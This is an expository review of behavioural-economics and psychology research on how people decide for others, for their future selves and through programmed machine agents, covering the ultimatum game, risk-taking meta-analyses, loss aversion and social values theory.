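# Deciding for Others, Deciding at a Distance, and Instructing a Machine Agent

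## What changes when a choice is made for another person, at a distance, or through a machine

People often make decisions that affect someone else, or that affect themselves only much later. Parents choose for their children, doctors choose treatments for their patients, and investors place other people's savings. More recently, people have begun handing decisions over in advance to machines, such as programs that negotiate prices or cars that drive themselves. Psychologists and economists have asked whether people choose differently in these cases than when they choose on the spot and for themselves. They often do, but the direction of the difference varies with the kind of decision.

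The ultimatum game, a standard exercise in experimental economics, can stand in for all of these decisions. One person, the proposer, suggests how to split something with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive what the proposer suggested; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose they are sharing 20 lottery tickets, and the proposer offers 3 and keeps 17. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, used offers of about this size, with a $30 prize at stake. A responder who cares only about winning should accept, since 3 tickets are better than none. But people usually refuse offers of around a fifth of the total, and proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, partly out of fairness and partly because they fear a refusal.

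### One offer, answered four ways

In the simplest case, the responder sees the offer on the screen and answers it immediately, for himself or herself. This is a direct choice, a decision a person makes in the moment about a situation that has actually arisen.

The responder might instead answer for a stranger, who will receive any tickets that result. Two small experiments on this had different results. Kim, Schnall and colleagues (2013), in *Social distance decreases responders' sensitivity to fairness in the ultimatum game*, asked 24 students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, and then to play for themselves, for the first person on the list and for the hundredth. The students accepted more unfair offers for the hundredth person than for themselves or the first, but the money was imaginary. Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010), in *Are irrational reactions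 to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, told 34 volunteers that some of the money would go to later participants, and found almost no difference in refusals. The volunteers refused 35.7 per cent of offers to themselves and 38.1 per cent of offers to someone else, although their skin conductance showed less arousal when the money was not their own. They also believed that the proposer was playing for a later participant, so they refused unfair offers even though this could not punish the person who had made them.

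The third version is a choice for oneself next month, and the delay can take more than one form. If the responder answers today and the draw takes place in a month, only the payoff is late. Osiński, Karbowski and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of delay and social distance*, delayed rewards by up to five years and found only weak signs that delay mattered more to people who mark down future rewards steeply. If the responder sees the offer today and answers tomorrow, the decision is late too, and the responder has had a night to calm down. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, imposed a 24-hour wait of this kind in a large internet experiment. The wait reduced refusals when people played for tickets in a lottery with large prizes, but not when they played for cash.

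A responder who uses a machine decides before seeing the offer, by marking "accept" or "refuse" on a form for every number of tickets the proposer might offer. A computer then applies the form to the actual offer. This is a programmed choice, a decision fixed in advance as an instruction for a machine agent to carry out. An agent here is someone or something that acts for another, as an estate agent does. A machine agent may be software, a robot or a vehicle, and the principal is the person who instructs it and receives the outcome. De Melo and colleagues found that people refused unfair offers more often through an agent than directly, whereas Kim and colleagues found that students refused them less often on behalf of a distant acquaintance.

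### Choosing for someone else

In a surrogate choice, such as answering for a stranger, one person decides and the outcome falls on another, who has no say. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, exclude couples who negotiate over a holiday and friends who give advice or guess what someone else would pick. The self-other difference is the gap between what people choose for themselves and what they choose for someone else in the same problem.

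Studies measure such gaps on different scales, so they often report a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. If one group accepts 6 offers on average and another accepts 5, and the standard deviation within each group is 2, then *d* is 0.5.

It is tempting to read a self-other difference as a mistake by the surrogate, but the measure says nothing about what the recipient wanted. A surrogate may not even be trying to match the recipient's wishes. Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making*, describe four perspectives that a surrogate can take, and each of them gives a different reason for an answer to the offer of 3 tickets:

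- An egocentric surrogate does what suits the surrogate, and might refuse for the satisfaction of punishing a mean proposer.
- A surrogate who simulates tries to work out what the recipient would choose, and refuses if the recipient seems the sort of person who would.
- A surrogate who projects asks "what would I do in that position?" and gives the same answer as for himself or herself.
- A benevolent surrogate does what seems best for the recipient, whatever the recipient might say, and so probably takes the tickets.

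Only simulation is meant to match the recipient's own choice. When both people in a game face the same offer, someone who projects faithfully should choose the same for the other person as for themselves. The result of Kim and colleagues is therefore a little odd, because the students' answers shifted even though they were asked what they would decide if they were in the other person's position, which should encourage projection.

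### Distance, and distance from whom

Construal level theory, an influential account in social psychology, treats choosing for a stranger and choosing for next month as versions of the same thing. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) defines psychological distance from a single reference point, the self in the here and now. Something can be distant from that point in time, space, social relation or likelihood. For the lottery tickets, that might mean a draw next month, a proposer on another continent, a recipient whom the responder hardly knows, or an offer that will probably never come.

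Construal level is how abstractly a person represents something, from concrete steps at the low end to purposes and general features at the high end. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The central claim of construal level theory is that distance causes people to think more abstractly, which then changes what they choose.

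This is harder to apply to the tickets than it looks, partly because a responder in an ultimatum game can be distant from several people. Studies have used the term "social distance" for more than one of these relationships. Kim and colleagues varied the distance between the person deciding and the person receiving. Osiński and colleagues varied how well the proposer and responder knew each other. They found that proposers offered less to people they were less close to, but the amount that responders would accept did not change.

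It is also unclear whether abstract thinking should make people accept or reject an unfair offer. From a distance, the offer could look like a question of fair shares or a chance to get something instead of nothing. Kim and colleagues take the second view: distance reduces the immediate sting of unfairness, so people accept more. De Melo and colleagues suggest that programming an agent may also lead people to think more abstractly, but they expect abstract thinking to strengthen principles such as fairness, so that people accept less. The same theory has therefore been used to explain opposite results, and it does not yet predict whether someone deciding at a distance will accept an offer of 3 tickets.

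### Two more games

The ultimatum game mixes motives. A proposer who offers 10 of 20 tickets may be fair or may be afraid of a refusal, and a responder who turns down 3 tickets also takes 17 away from someone who behaved badly. The impunity game removes the responder's power over the proposer's payoff. If the proposer offers 3 of 20 tickets, acceptance still leaves the two with 17 and 3, but after a refusal the proposer keeps 17 and the responder gets nothing. Refusing is symbolic and makes the split more unequal. Proposers offer less in this game than in the ultimatum game, but more than the zero that a purely self-interested proposer would offer.

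In the prisoner's dilemma nobody makes an offer. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other has chosen, with payoffs such as these:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | $3 each | First $0, second $5 |
| First player defects | First $5, second $0 | $1 each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does ($5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, $1 instead of $0 if the other defects), but if both defect, they earn $1 each instead of the $3 each they would have earned by cooperating. In some experiments the players move in sequence, so the second player replies to a known move. This lets researchers compare replies made on the spot with replies decided beforehand.

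### How an instruction differs from a direct choice

Instructing a machine agent differs from choosing directly in five ways, and an experiment can include some of them without the others.

- It comes earlier. The responder decides before there is an offer to be annoyed by. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, note the objection that answers of this kind may be too "psychologically cold" to stand for behaviour in natural settings.
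- It covers cases that may never arise. In one game that Brandts and Charness describe, 66 responders each said what they would do if the first player passed the decision to them. Only five first players did so, and the other 61 answers had no effect on anybody's payoff.
- It covers several cases at once. Someone who answers for every offer from 0 to 20 tickets sees the answers side by side and may want them to be consistent. A single rule can do the same job: Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) had responders name a minimum acceptable offer, which settles every case above and below it. The way the experimenter puts the question matters too. In a $10 ultimatum game that Brandts and Charness report, people who named their minimum outright asked for $4.00 on average, while the choices of people who went through specific offers implied a minimum of $2.33.
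- Something else carries it out. The principal need not be there when the refusal arrives, and the other player deals with a machine.
- It may be vague. A form with a box for every offer leaves the agent nothing to decide. In a negotiation experiment, by contrast, de Melo and colleagues had people respond to three example offers in each of seven rounds, and told them that the agent would use machine learning to work out the rest. Those principals had not chosen what the agent would do with an offer they had never seen.

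Economists have long used a procedure, the strategy method, that shares the first three features but involves no machine. People state in advance what they would do in every case that could arise, and the experimenter then applies the relevant answer. Standard game theory predicts that people will make the same choices as they would after seeing the offer, because the answer for 3 tickets takes effect only if the offer is 3 tickets. *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method* identifies a reason to doubt this: a person who has seen the offer has information that a person filling in the form lacks.

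The evidence mostly favours the standard prediction. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons between the strategy method and direct choice. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine were mixed. In all five studies that bore on punishment, however, people punished or refused more on the spot than in advance. Five studies are not many, and *Strategy vs. direct-response method (2026)*, a much larger experiment with over 8,000 participants, found that deciding in advance did not change how often people refused unfair offers. It did reduce refusals of fair offers, which look like mistakes. Neither source gives a reason to expect people to be harsher when they decide in advance, so the extra refusals that de Melo and colleagues saw through agents need further explanation.

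### Who keeps the tickets

Instructing a machine agent is a choice for oneself, made early and carried out by the machine. It differs from surrogate choice, in which a person decides for someone else, who lives with the result. An agent acts on somebody's behalf, as a surrogate does, but the person who instructs it is the one represented. In the experiments of de Melo and colleagues, participants received any tickets their agents secured, and in most of the machine experiments the principal likewise keeps the payoff.

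Findings about surrogate choice therefore apply to machine agents only by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on why people choose differently for others than for themselves. If people accept 3 tickets for a stranger because the insult and the loss are the stranger's, that reason doesn't apply when they instruct an agent to act for them, because the insult and the loss are then their own. If they accept because they are removed from the heat of the moment, that reason could still apply, since a person instructing an agent is also removed from it.

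A choice can also be both programmed and surrogate. An engineer who decides in advance how a self-driving car will behave is giving an instruction that mainly affects passengers and pedestrians. De Melo and colleagues extend their conclusions to the designers of such vehicles, but their participants were all deciding about their own tickets. The experiments therefore did not test whether the conclusions hold when the choice affects other people.

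## Whether people take more or less risk for others

The experiments in which people answered an unfair offer for somebody else were small and had conflicting results. Psychologists and economists have studied risk much more thoroughly, so risk is a better place to look for differences between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. A typical problem offers £20 for certain or a 20 per cent chance of £100. Both options are worth £20 on average, so someone who prefers the certain £20 is risk-averse and someone who prefers the gamble is risk-seeking. Researchers ask the same people to choose for themselves and for another person, or give the two tasks to separate groups, and compare how often people gamble in each task.

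In some studies, the risk has no stated probability. Participants say, for example, whether a friend should start a new relationship or whether a patient should have a treatment that might go wrong.

### Opposite differences that cancel out

Batteux and colleagues' meta-analysis of 49 studies with 7,576 participants found almost no average difference between the risks people took for others and for themselves. It averaged the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average effect size was g = 0.009, where a positive value means that people took more risk for others and a negative value means that they took less. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) was −0.09 to 0.11.

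The picture changes when the studies are sorted by the kind of decision:

| Decision | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 9 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Money, all studies | 54 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Money, gains only | 24 | 0.16 | −0.003 to 0.33 |
| Money, losses only | 12 | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |
| Money, gain or loss possible | 18 | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.16 |

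People took more risk when deciding about a friend's love life than about their own, by about half a standard deviation. They took less risk with another person's health than with their own, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With money, there was no difference overall.

These effects nearly cancel out in the overall average. The nine relationship results average 0.55 and contribute about +5.0 to the total, the fifteen medical results average −0.27 and contribute about −4.0, and the 54 money results contribute only about +0.5. Dividing the sum by 78 gives 0.02. The actual analysis weights the results and counts each study once, but the effects cancel in the same way. With twice as many relationship results, the average would have been about 0.07, and with twice as many medical results, about −0.03. The overall average therefore depends on which decisions researchers happened to study,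 and it can't be used to predict what a doctor or a friend will do.

In the money studies, too, two smaller effects partly offset each other. People are usually cautious about gains but inclined to gamble over losses. Given a choice between losing £20 for certain and a 20 per cent chance of losing £100, many take the gamble. Both tendencies seem to have weakened when people chose for others. They took slightly more risk with gains, although the interval for that estimate just includes zero, and less risk with losses. Batteux and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people feel less strongly about a risk when it falls on someone else.

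They also report results for gains and losses across all three domains, but these add little because all 12 loss-only results came from money studies and all seven results for a loss with some chance of recovery came from medical ones. A regression that holds other features of the studies constant is more useful. There, the gap between relationship and money decisions remained (0.53, p = .014), and so did the gap between losses and gains (−0.44, p = .004). The gap between medical and money decisions was less certain (−0.36, p = .057).

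Who the other person was made surprisingly little difference. If psychological distance drives self-other differences, choices for a stranger should differ more from one's own than choices for a friend or relative. Batteux and colleagues expected this, but across all the studies they found no reliable effect of the recipient (p = .58 for close others compared with strangers). Their estimates for medical decisions also don't support their conclusion that people take less risk in these decisions for someone close than for a stranger. The average effect was −0.26 for close others and −0.32 for strangers, and only the first was statistically significant, probably because it rested on 11 effect sizes and the second on four.

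### Imaginary operations and small change

The comparison between domains has a serious weakness, because it often compares hypothetical life-and-death medical decisions with real decisions about a few pounds. All of the medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical, so people may have given the answer that made them look responsible or encouraging. Many of the money decisions were real, but the stakes were small. In all but one of the studies, the sums ran to two or three digits, and studies that paid participants usually converted the results into single-digit payments.

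The relationship result is also narrower than its size suggests. Every study behind it used or adapted scenarios that Beisswanger and colleagues published in 2003. *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money*, a later paper by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, notes that in studies of this kind people took more risk for others only in minor relationship decisions, and that the difference disappeared in important ones. It also reports that the extra caution in medical decisions disappears when the outcomes are small. The difference between relationship and medical decisions may therefore partly reflect how serious the decisions were.

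The results of the money studies also vary surprisingly little. If 31 studies differed only by chance, Q, the usual measure of their variation, should be around 30. Batteux and colleagues report 11.4, which is very low for a literature they themselves call contradictory. They may have overestimated the sampling error in the individual studies. If so, the true intervals for money are narrower than those in the table, and the evidence for a real difference with gains is a little stronger than it looks.

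Publication bias seems a smaller worry, because about a third of the effect sizes came from unpublished work and these did not differ reliably from the published ones. One standard correction added ten hypothetical missing studies and moved the overall average to −0.09, but the interval still included zero.

### Two other meta-analyses

Polman and Wu (2020) reviewed the same question in *Decision making for others involving risk* and found that people take slightly more risk for others on average. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gives their overall estimate as d = 0.10. Mayiwar also reports that their review found considerably more caution for others in hypothetical scenarios with high stakes, with much larger effects of between −0.66 and −0.78. Like Batteux and colleagues, Polman and Wu found that the difference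 depended on the domain, the recipient and whether the problem involved gains or losses.

The two averages are closer than the labels "no difference" and "a small difference" suggest, because 0.10 lies just inside the interval Batteux and colleagues found. Since the effects differ in direction between domains, a modest change in the mix of studies would be enough to move the average from one figure to the other.

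Many ordinary decisions by a reviewer can change that mix. Besides studies of advice, Batteux and colleagues excluded studies in which people only rated the options and experiments in which participants chose real outcomes for themselves but imaginary ones for others. They also excluded medical and relationship studies that converted the outcomes into money, because participants might have treated those problems as financial. Their main search ended in March 2017, but they added some studies later.

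The averages for gains and losses also depend on how researchers classify the decisions. Batteux and colleagues classed treatment for an illness as a loss with a possible gain, since the patient starts out ill and might recover, but they classed vaccination as a gain. Another team could reasonably class vaccination as avoiding a loss, and would then get different averages from the same experiments.

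Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical outcomes (0.04, p = .80), while the largest effects that Mayiwar cites from Polman and Wu come from hypothetical scenarios. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict, because the only real outcomes available to Batteux and colleagues were financial. No experiment of this kind has assigned real surgery, so their result can't show that people would choose a relative's operation in the way they answer a questionnaire about one.

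An earlier meta-analysis by Atanasov covered studies from before 2012. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) reproduces its abstract, but that title is accurate only for choices with possible losses. In those choices, people were more cautious for others (d = 0.33, from 14 effect sizes; Atanasov's positive values mean more caution for others). When only gains were possible, there was no difference (d = −0.06). People were also more cautious for others when the chooser and the recipient had a reciprocal relationship (0.33, compared with 0.11 without one). Atanasov calls that difference marginally significant, but a p-value of .155 is weak evidence.

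### What loss aversion predicts

Atanasov's result seems to conflict with the well-known claim that people are less afraid of losses when they choose for others. If that claim were true, people should take more risk for others when losses are possible. Working through how loss aversion affects a particular gamble helps show whether the two findings really conflict.

Suppose a coin toss pays $17 on heads and costs $10 on tails. On average it earns $3.50, which is half of 17 minus half of 10. A loss-averse person gives the $10 loss more weight than a $10 gain:

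- If losses count double, the $10 loss weighs as much as a $20 gain. The gamble is then worth 8.50 − 10 = −1.50, and the person refuses it.
- If losses count one and a half times, the loss weighs as much as a $15 gain. The gamble is worth 8.50 − 7.50 = 1, and the person accepts it.

A person switches from accepting the gamble to rejecting it when the weight they put on losses rises above 17 divided by 10, or 1.7. Someone who gives losses a weight of 2 for themselves but 1.5 for a friend would reject the gamble for themselves and accept it for the friend.

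Loss aversion can explain the difference only when a gamble mixes gains with losses. If neither option offers a gain, the extra weight on losses affects both equally. Counting losses double turns a certain loss of £20 into £40, and a 20 per cent chance of losing £100 into a 20 per cent chance of losing £200, which is also an average loss of £40. So loss aversion alone cannot explain why people gamble to avoid a certain loss, or why they do so less for others. One possible explanation is that each further pound of loss hurts a little less than the one before.

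Lower loss aversion for others is therefore compatible with more caution for others in problems that involve only losses. The direct evidence on lower loss aversion comes from 18 results for money decisions in which participants could either gain or lose. Batteux and colleagues found an average of −0.02 across these results, with no sign of the extra risk that lower loss aversion predicts. However, the interval reaches 0.16, so a small effect is still possible, and the category mixes investment tasks with simple gambles.

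### Paid gambles with gains and losses

The individual experiments support the idea more. In *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (2012), Polman reported eight studies in which people choosing for others showed less loss aversion. The studies covered gambling, choices without risk and social matters such as being liked.

*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2013) reports a large paid experiment with a random sample of the Danish population. According to Lund University, where two of the researchers worked, participants made a series of choices between a riskier gamble and a safer one. One group chose for themselves, another chose for someone else, and a third made choices that paid both themselves and another participant. When losing money was impossible, all three groups took about the same amount of risk. When losses were possible, all three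 became more cautious, but the increase was smaller in the two groups whose choices affected another person than in the group choosing only for themselves.

The weak point is how Andersson and colleagues inferred loss aversion from these choices. They assumed a particular formula for how people value money, with a kink at zero where losses begin, and estimated the kink size that best fitted the choices. Füllbrunn and Luhan object in *Decision making for others* that simpler tests, which assume no such formula, could not rule out that the groups were equally loss averse. They add that Vieider and colleagues (2016) reproduced the result only when using the same formula. With other formulas, including ones that allow for people misjudging probabilities, Vieider and colleagues found no significant difference.

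Füllbrunn and Luhan measured loss aversion more directly. They offered each participant six lotteries that each paid €6 for a win. The loss rose from €2 in the first lottery to €7 in the last, and participants accepted or refused each one. A computer then picked one lottery at random and paid it out, with any loss deducted from the €10 participants received for attending. The largest loss a person accepts shows how heavily they weigh losses relative to gains. Someone who accepts losses only up to €4 weighs them about 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times as heavily as gains.

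Füllbrunn and Luhan ran the experiment at two universities, one in the Netherlands and one in Germany. Of the 142 participants, 53 chose for themselves, 40 chose for a random stranger with no effect on their own pay, and 49 made one choice that applied to both themselves and a stranger. The researchers then dropped the 12 per cent who answered inconsistently, for example by refusing a small loss but accepting a larger one.

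The median person choosing for themselves accepted losses up to €4 (a weight of 1.5), while the median person choosing for a stranger accepted losses up to €5 (a weight of 1.2). The medians are only one step apart on a scale of six lotteries, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The median person would accept a coin toss that pays $17 or costs $10 in both cases, since both weights are below 1.7. If the toss paid $13 or cost $10, they would refuse it for themselves but accept it for a stranger.

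When the choice applied to both people, however, the median returned to 1.5, the same as when participants chose only for themselves. This conflicts with the findings of Andersson and colleagues, whose Danish participants took more risk even when their own money was also at stake. Füllbrunn and Luhan think earlier studies disagreed because only some of them included the decision-maker's own payoff. That would explain why Vieider and colleagues, whose participants shared in the outcome, did not find a robust difference, but it would not explain the Danish result.

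The disagreement also affects how far these findings might extend to machine agents, because the person instructing the machine usually keeps the payoff. If loss aversion falls only when the decision-maker has nothing at stake, these experiments give no reason to expect people to instruct a machine to take more risk than they would take themselves.

Other paid experiments suggest the opposite. In *Risk-taking on behalf of others*, Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2020) used three methods to measure how much risk each participant took with their own money and with someone else's. Participants showed a weak tendency to take less risk with the other person's money. Yet they believed that other people take more risk with money that isn't theirs, so popular suspicion of people who manage others' money may exceed what their behaviour justifies.

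### Larger sums and working professionals

One objection to the financial studies is that people feel little responsibility for a stranger's £5. If they become careful when the sums are larger, their financial decisions might look more like medical ones. Batteux and colleagues tested this in two online experiments in the United Kingdom, in which participants chose between a certain amount and a gamble with the same average value.

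In one experiment, 120 people made hypothetical choices, half of them about sums of £5 to £100 and half about sums of £50,000 to £1,000,000. Participants chose the gamble 34 per cent of the time for a stranger and 29 per cent for themselves. The difference came entirely from choices about gains (d = 0.35), and there was almost no difference for losses (d = 0.01). The larger sums did not reliably change how careful people were for others.

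The follow-up had 276 participants and real bonus payments. Again, people took more risk for others with gains (d = 0.22) but not with losses (d = 0.06). This time the size of the sums mattered. People took more risk for others in the group with larger sums (d = 0.25), and there was almost no difference in the group with smaller ones (d = 0.05). The researchers had expected larger sums to make people more cautious when deciding for others.

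This is useful evidence against a general rule that people become more cautious as stakes rise, but the real stakes were still low, far below those of a fund manager investing a client's pension. The "large" sums in the paid experiment ranged from £2.50 to £50, and the choices that determined payment in that group were between £2.50 for certain and a 20 per cent chance of £12.50, as a gain or as a loss. Anyone whose bonus came out negative received no bonus, so the losses were not entirely real.

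Mayiwar came closer to studying such people, though only with hypothetical decisions. The four experiments had 1,337 participants in Norway, who were financial advisers at a trade union, local government managers, hospital managers and a general sample of employees and leaders. Mayiwar preregistered the experiments, publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each group considered a safe and a risky plan for a problem about pension investments, job losses or salary negotiations. Some participants decided for themselves and the rest for a client or colleague. Everyone saw the problem twice, described once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses.

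On a nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the risky plan, the averages for people deciding for themselves and people deciding for others were no more than 0.05 apart in three of the experiments. The largest gap was among the financial advisers, who averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for a client, and it was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis of which plan people picked, Mayiwar found that the advisers chose the risky one less often for clients, but this did not happen in the other three experiments.

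The wording of the problem, by contrast, made a difference every time. Preference for the risky plan was 0.3 to 0.4 points higher when the problem was worded in terms of losses, whether people were choosing for themselves or for someone else. Choosing for others did not detectably reduce the usual tendency to gamble when facing losses, although the earlier financial studies had suggested it would.

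These results make the large effects for high-stakes scenarios in Polman and Wu look less dependable, at least outside medicine. The three workplace experiments each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 to 0.39, and the general sample had the same chance of detecting one of 0.25, so differences of 0.66 or more should have been easy to detect. An average difference of 0.10 would probably have gone undetected in all four. Mayiwar also acknowledges that the samples were too small to detect a framing effect that was merely weaker when people chose for others, which is what the financial studies had led researchers to expect.

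## Why choices for others differ: weaker feelings, social values and accountability

Research on risk finds that people are bolder with a friend's love life than with their own, but more careful with another person's health. Neither caring less about others nor being more careful on their behalf can explain both findings. Researchers have therefore looked for causes that could make choices either more or less cautious, chiefly weaker feelings, social norms and the expectation of having to answer for the result.

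### Weaker feelings

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that people who face a risk respond partly to the fear or dread they feel while deciding. These feelings differ from the disappointment a gambler expects to feel after losing, which standard theories can count as one more consequence.

Such feelings grow stronger when the outcome is close or easy to picture vividly, but they hardly change with the odds. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people said how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful electric shock. As the chance of the bad outcome rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the amount they would pay to avoid the loss rose from $1 to $18, while the amount for the shock rose only from $7 to $10. People often act on their fear when it conflicts with their calculations.

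Someone choosing for another person presumably feels less of this fear. People also underestimate how much feelings influence others, a bias known as an empathy gap. Both effects should make a surrogate rely more on calculation, and so come closer to risk neutrality, which means caring only about the average payoff.

Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, put the idea into a formula. They scored people from 1 (always takes the sure amount) to 8 (always gambles), with 4.5 as neutral, and proposed that people guess someone else's score like this:

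predicted score = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × 4.5

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and represents how far people project their own feelings onto the other person. With *w* at 0.6, a cautious person who scores 3 predicts 3.6 for someone else, and a gambler who scores 6 predicts 5.4, so both predictions are closer to the middle than the person's own score.

Hsee and Weber wrote the formula for predictions, but it extends easily to choices. People should be less cautious about gains and less ready to gamble over losses when they choose for others than when they choose for themselves, as they seemed to be in the money studies that Batteux and colleagues reviewed. A study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, also fits. Anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves, but their anxiety did not predict how cautious they were for somebody else.

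Medical choices fit the weaker-feelings explanation less well. In the six medical results that Batteux and colleagues classed as gains, weaker feelings should have made people take more risk for others. On average they took less (−0.20), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Batteux and colleagues also expected real payments to widen the self-other difference by arousing stronger feelings than hypothetical ones, but the difference was no wider with real payments.

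Mayiwar tested the mechanism more directly by asking the Norwegian professionals how calm or aroused they had felt while choosing. Only the local government managers reported clearly less arousal when deciding for a colleague (3.82 on a nine-point scale, against 4.59 for themselves), but their preference for the risky plan hardly differed between the two choices. Across all four experiments combined, arousal was about a quarter of a point lower when participants decided for others. These results give the theory little support, but this was not a strong test. Participants rated their arousal once, after making both choices, and most were fairly calm to begin with, which left little feeling to weaken.

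### Wrong guesses about other people

The empathy gap suggests that surrogates may also produce the same result by trying to choose what the recipient would choose and guessing wrong.

People do misjudge how much risk others will take. Hsee and Weber asked 99 University of Chicago students to choose between a coin toss for $2,000 and sure amounts from $400 to $1,600, and then to predict what a typical American student would choose. The students expected others to take more risk than they would themselves, whether the money was a prize or a fine. The formula implies this result because the students were cautious about both prizes and fines, so a guess closer to neutral was a guess of more risk.

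Hsee and Weber then tested whether the students simply had a stereotype of Americans as adventurous. They asked 159 students in a college dining hall to predict the choices of students across the United States, of students on their own campus, or of whoever was sitting closest. The gap was as large for the campus as for the country, which counts against the stereotype explanation. It vanished for the person sitting closest, even though the students had only been told to look at that person for a second. In a third study, 141 students at Ohio State University could earn $50 for a perfect set of predictions. They still overestimated how much risk the average student would take, but not how much risk their neighbour preferred.

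In *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) found that people mispredicted others' risk preferences. Where people were cautious, they expected others to be less cautious, and where they were risk-seeking, they expected others to be less risk-seeking.

None of this shows that surrogates act on their predictions, and one scenario suggests that they don't. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, when the only alternative was to walk five miles. The students thought they would be more worried than the average student (3.71 against 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5) and more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Surrogates who acted on this belief would choose to stay in the taxi more often for others than for themselves.

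Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, adapted the scenario and had students choose for a friend. About 26 per cent of those deciding for themselves stayed in the taxi, but only 16 per cent of those deciding for a friend had the friend stay. This difference alone was not statistically significant at the usual level, but the scenario was one of twelve, and the others showed much the same pattern.

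### Choosing what one is supposed to choose

Stone and colleagues were testing social values theory, which Stone and Allgaier proposed in 2008. According to this theory, people deciding for themselves weigh many things, including effort, embarrassment and what others will think. When they decide for someone else, they mostly follow a norm based on what their social group approves of, and the recipient's own tastes have little influence. The theory therefore predicts that people will take more risks for others than for themselves if their group admires risk-taking, and fewer if it admires caution.

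In earlier experiments, Stone and Allgaier had found only that people took more risk for others than for themselves, or the same amount. These results left open a simpler explanation, that people admire risk-taking in general. The 2013 study looked for decisions about physical safety in which people would take less risk for others.

Stone and colleagues first measured the social values separately. They gave 309 students 31 short dilemmas, such as whether to take a pill to stay up studying or whether to ask an attractive person to dance. The students said what they would do and what their "ideal self" would do, and rated how far their social group would approve of each option. In the safety dilemmas, students said they would take the risk 43.2 per cent of the time and their ideal self would take it 29.8 per cent of the time. In the relationship dilemmas, the figures were 33.9 per cent for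 themselves and 63.1 per cent for their ideal self. Students also expected more approval for avoiding safety risks and for taking relationship risks.

The main experiment used eight safety and four relationship dilemmas and 270 different students. One group decided for themselves. The other two each named a friend with similar values, and either decided for that friend or predicted what the friend would decide. The percentages of risky choices were:

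| | Decided for themselves | Predicted for a friend | Decided for a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30.5 | 32.4 | 18.0 |
| Relationships | 54.9 | 53.1 | 77.2 |

All twelve dilemmas showed a difference in the expected direction, although only seven differences were individually significant. The largest in the safety set concerned a plane seat next to a passenger with flu. Of the students deciding for themselves, 49 per cent kept the seat, compared with 16 per cent of those deciding for a friend. In another dilemma, 58 per cent chose to ask someone to dance when deciding for themselves, and 91 per cent chose this for a friend.

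These results count against the idea that choices for others differ because surrogates guess wrong. The students expected their friends to behave much as they themselves would, yet still chose differently for them, so bad guesses can't have produced this particular difference. Bad guesses may matter more with strangers, since Hsee and Weber's results suggest that people predict close friends well.

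The results also count against the explanation that people feel less fear for a friend than for themselves. Fear of rejection might well keep people from asking for a dance, and a weaker fear would explain why they choose it for a friend. But weaker fear should also have made students readier to let a friend put up a heavy shelf that might fall on someone, and they were less ready to do so. While 23 per cent would put it up themselves, 11 per cent chose that for a friend.

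A second experiment, with 312 students, covered public health emergencies and hand washing. Students deciding for a friend chose stricter precautions than they chose for themselves, such as wearing a surgical mask more of the time during a bird flu outbreak. Students predicting a friend's behaviour showed the opposite pattern, expecting the friend to be less careful than themselves. Stone and colleagues suggest they did so because people like to think of themselves as better than average, and being careful counts as better in an epidemic.

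### Can social values theory be wrong?

Batteux and colleagues object that social values are hard to identify, so it is hard to predict what people will choose for others. Unless researchers measure those values separately from the choices, the theory is close to unfalsifiable, because it can explain either cautious or bold choices by surrogates by assuming that society values them.

The pretest in the 2013 study is a good answer to this, because it fixed the predictions before anyone chose for a friend. It also allowed a finer test, which found that dilemmas with stronger social value tended to have larger self-other differences, with a correlation of .69 after allowing for the contrast between safety and relationships. However, the correlation is based on only twelve dilemmas. It also depended mostly on the ideal-self measure for safety and the approval ratings for relationships, which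 fits a bit awkwardly with a theory that has a single notion of value.

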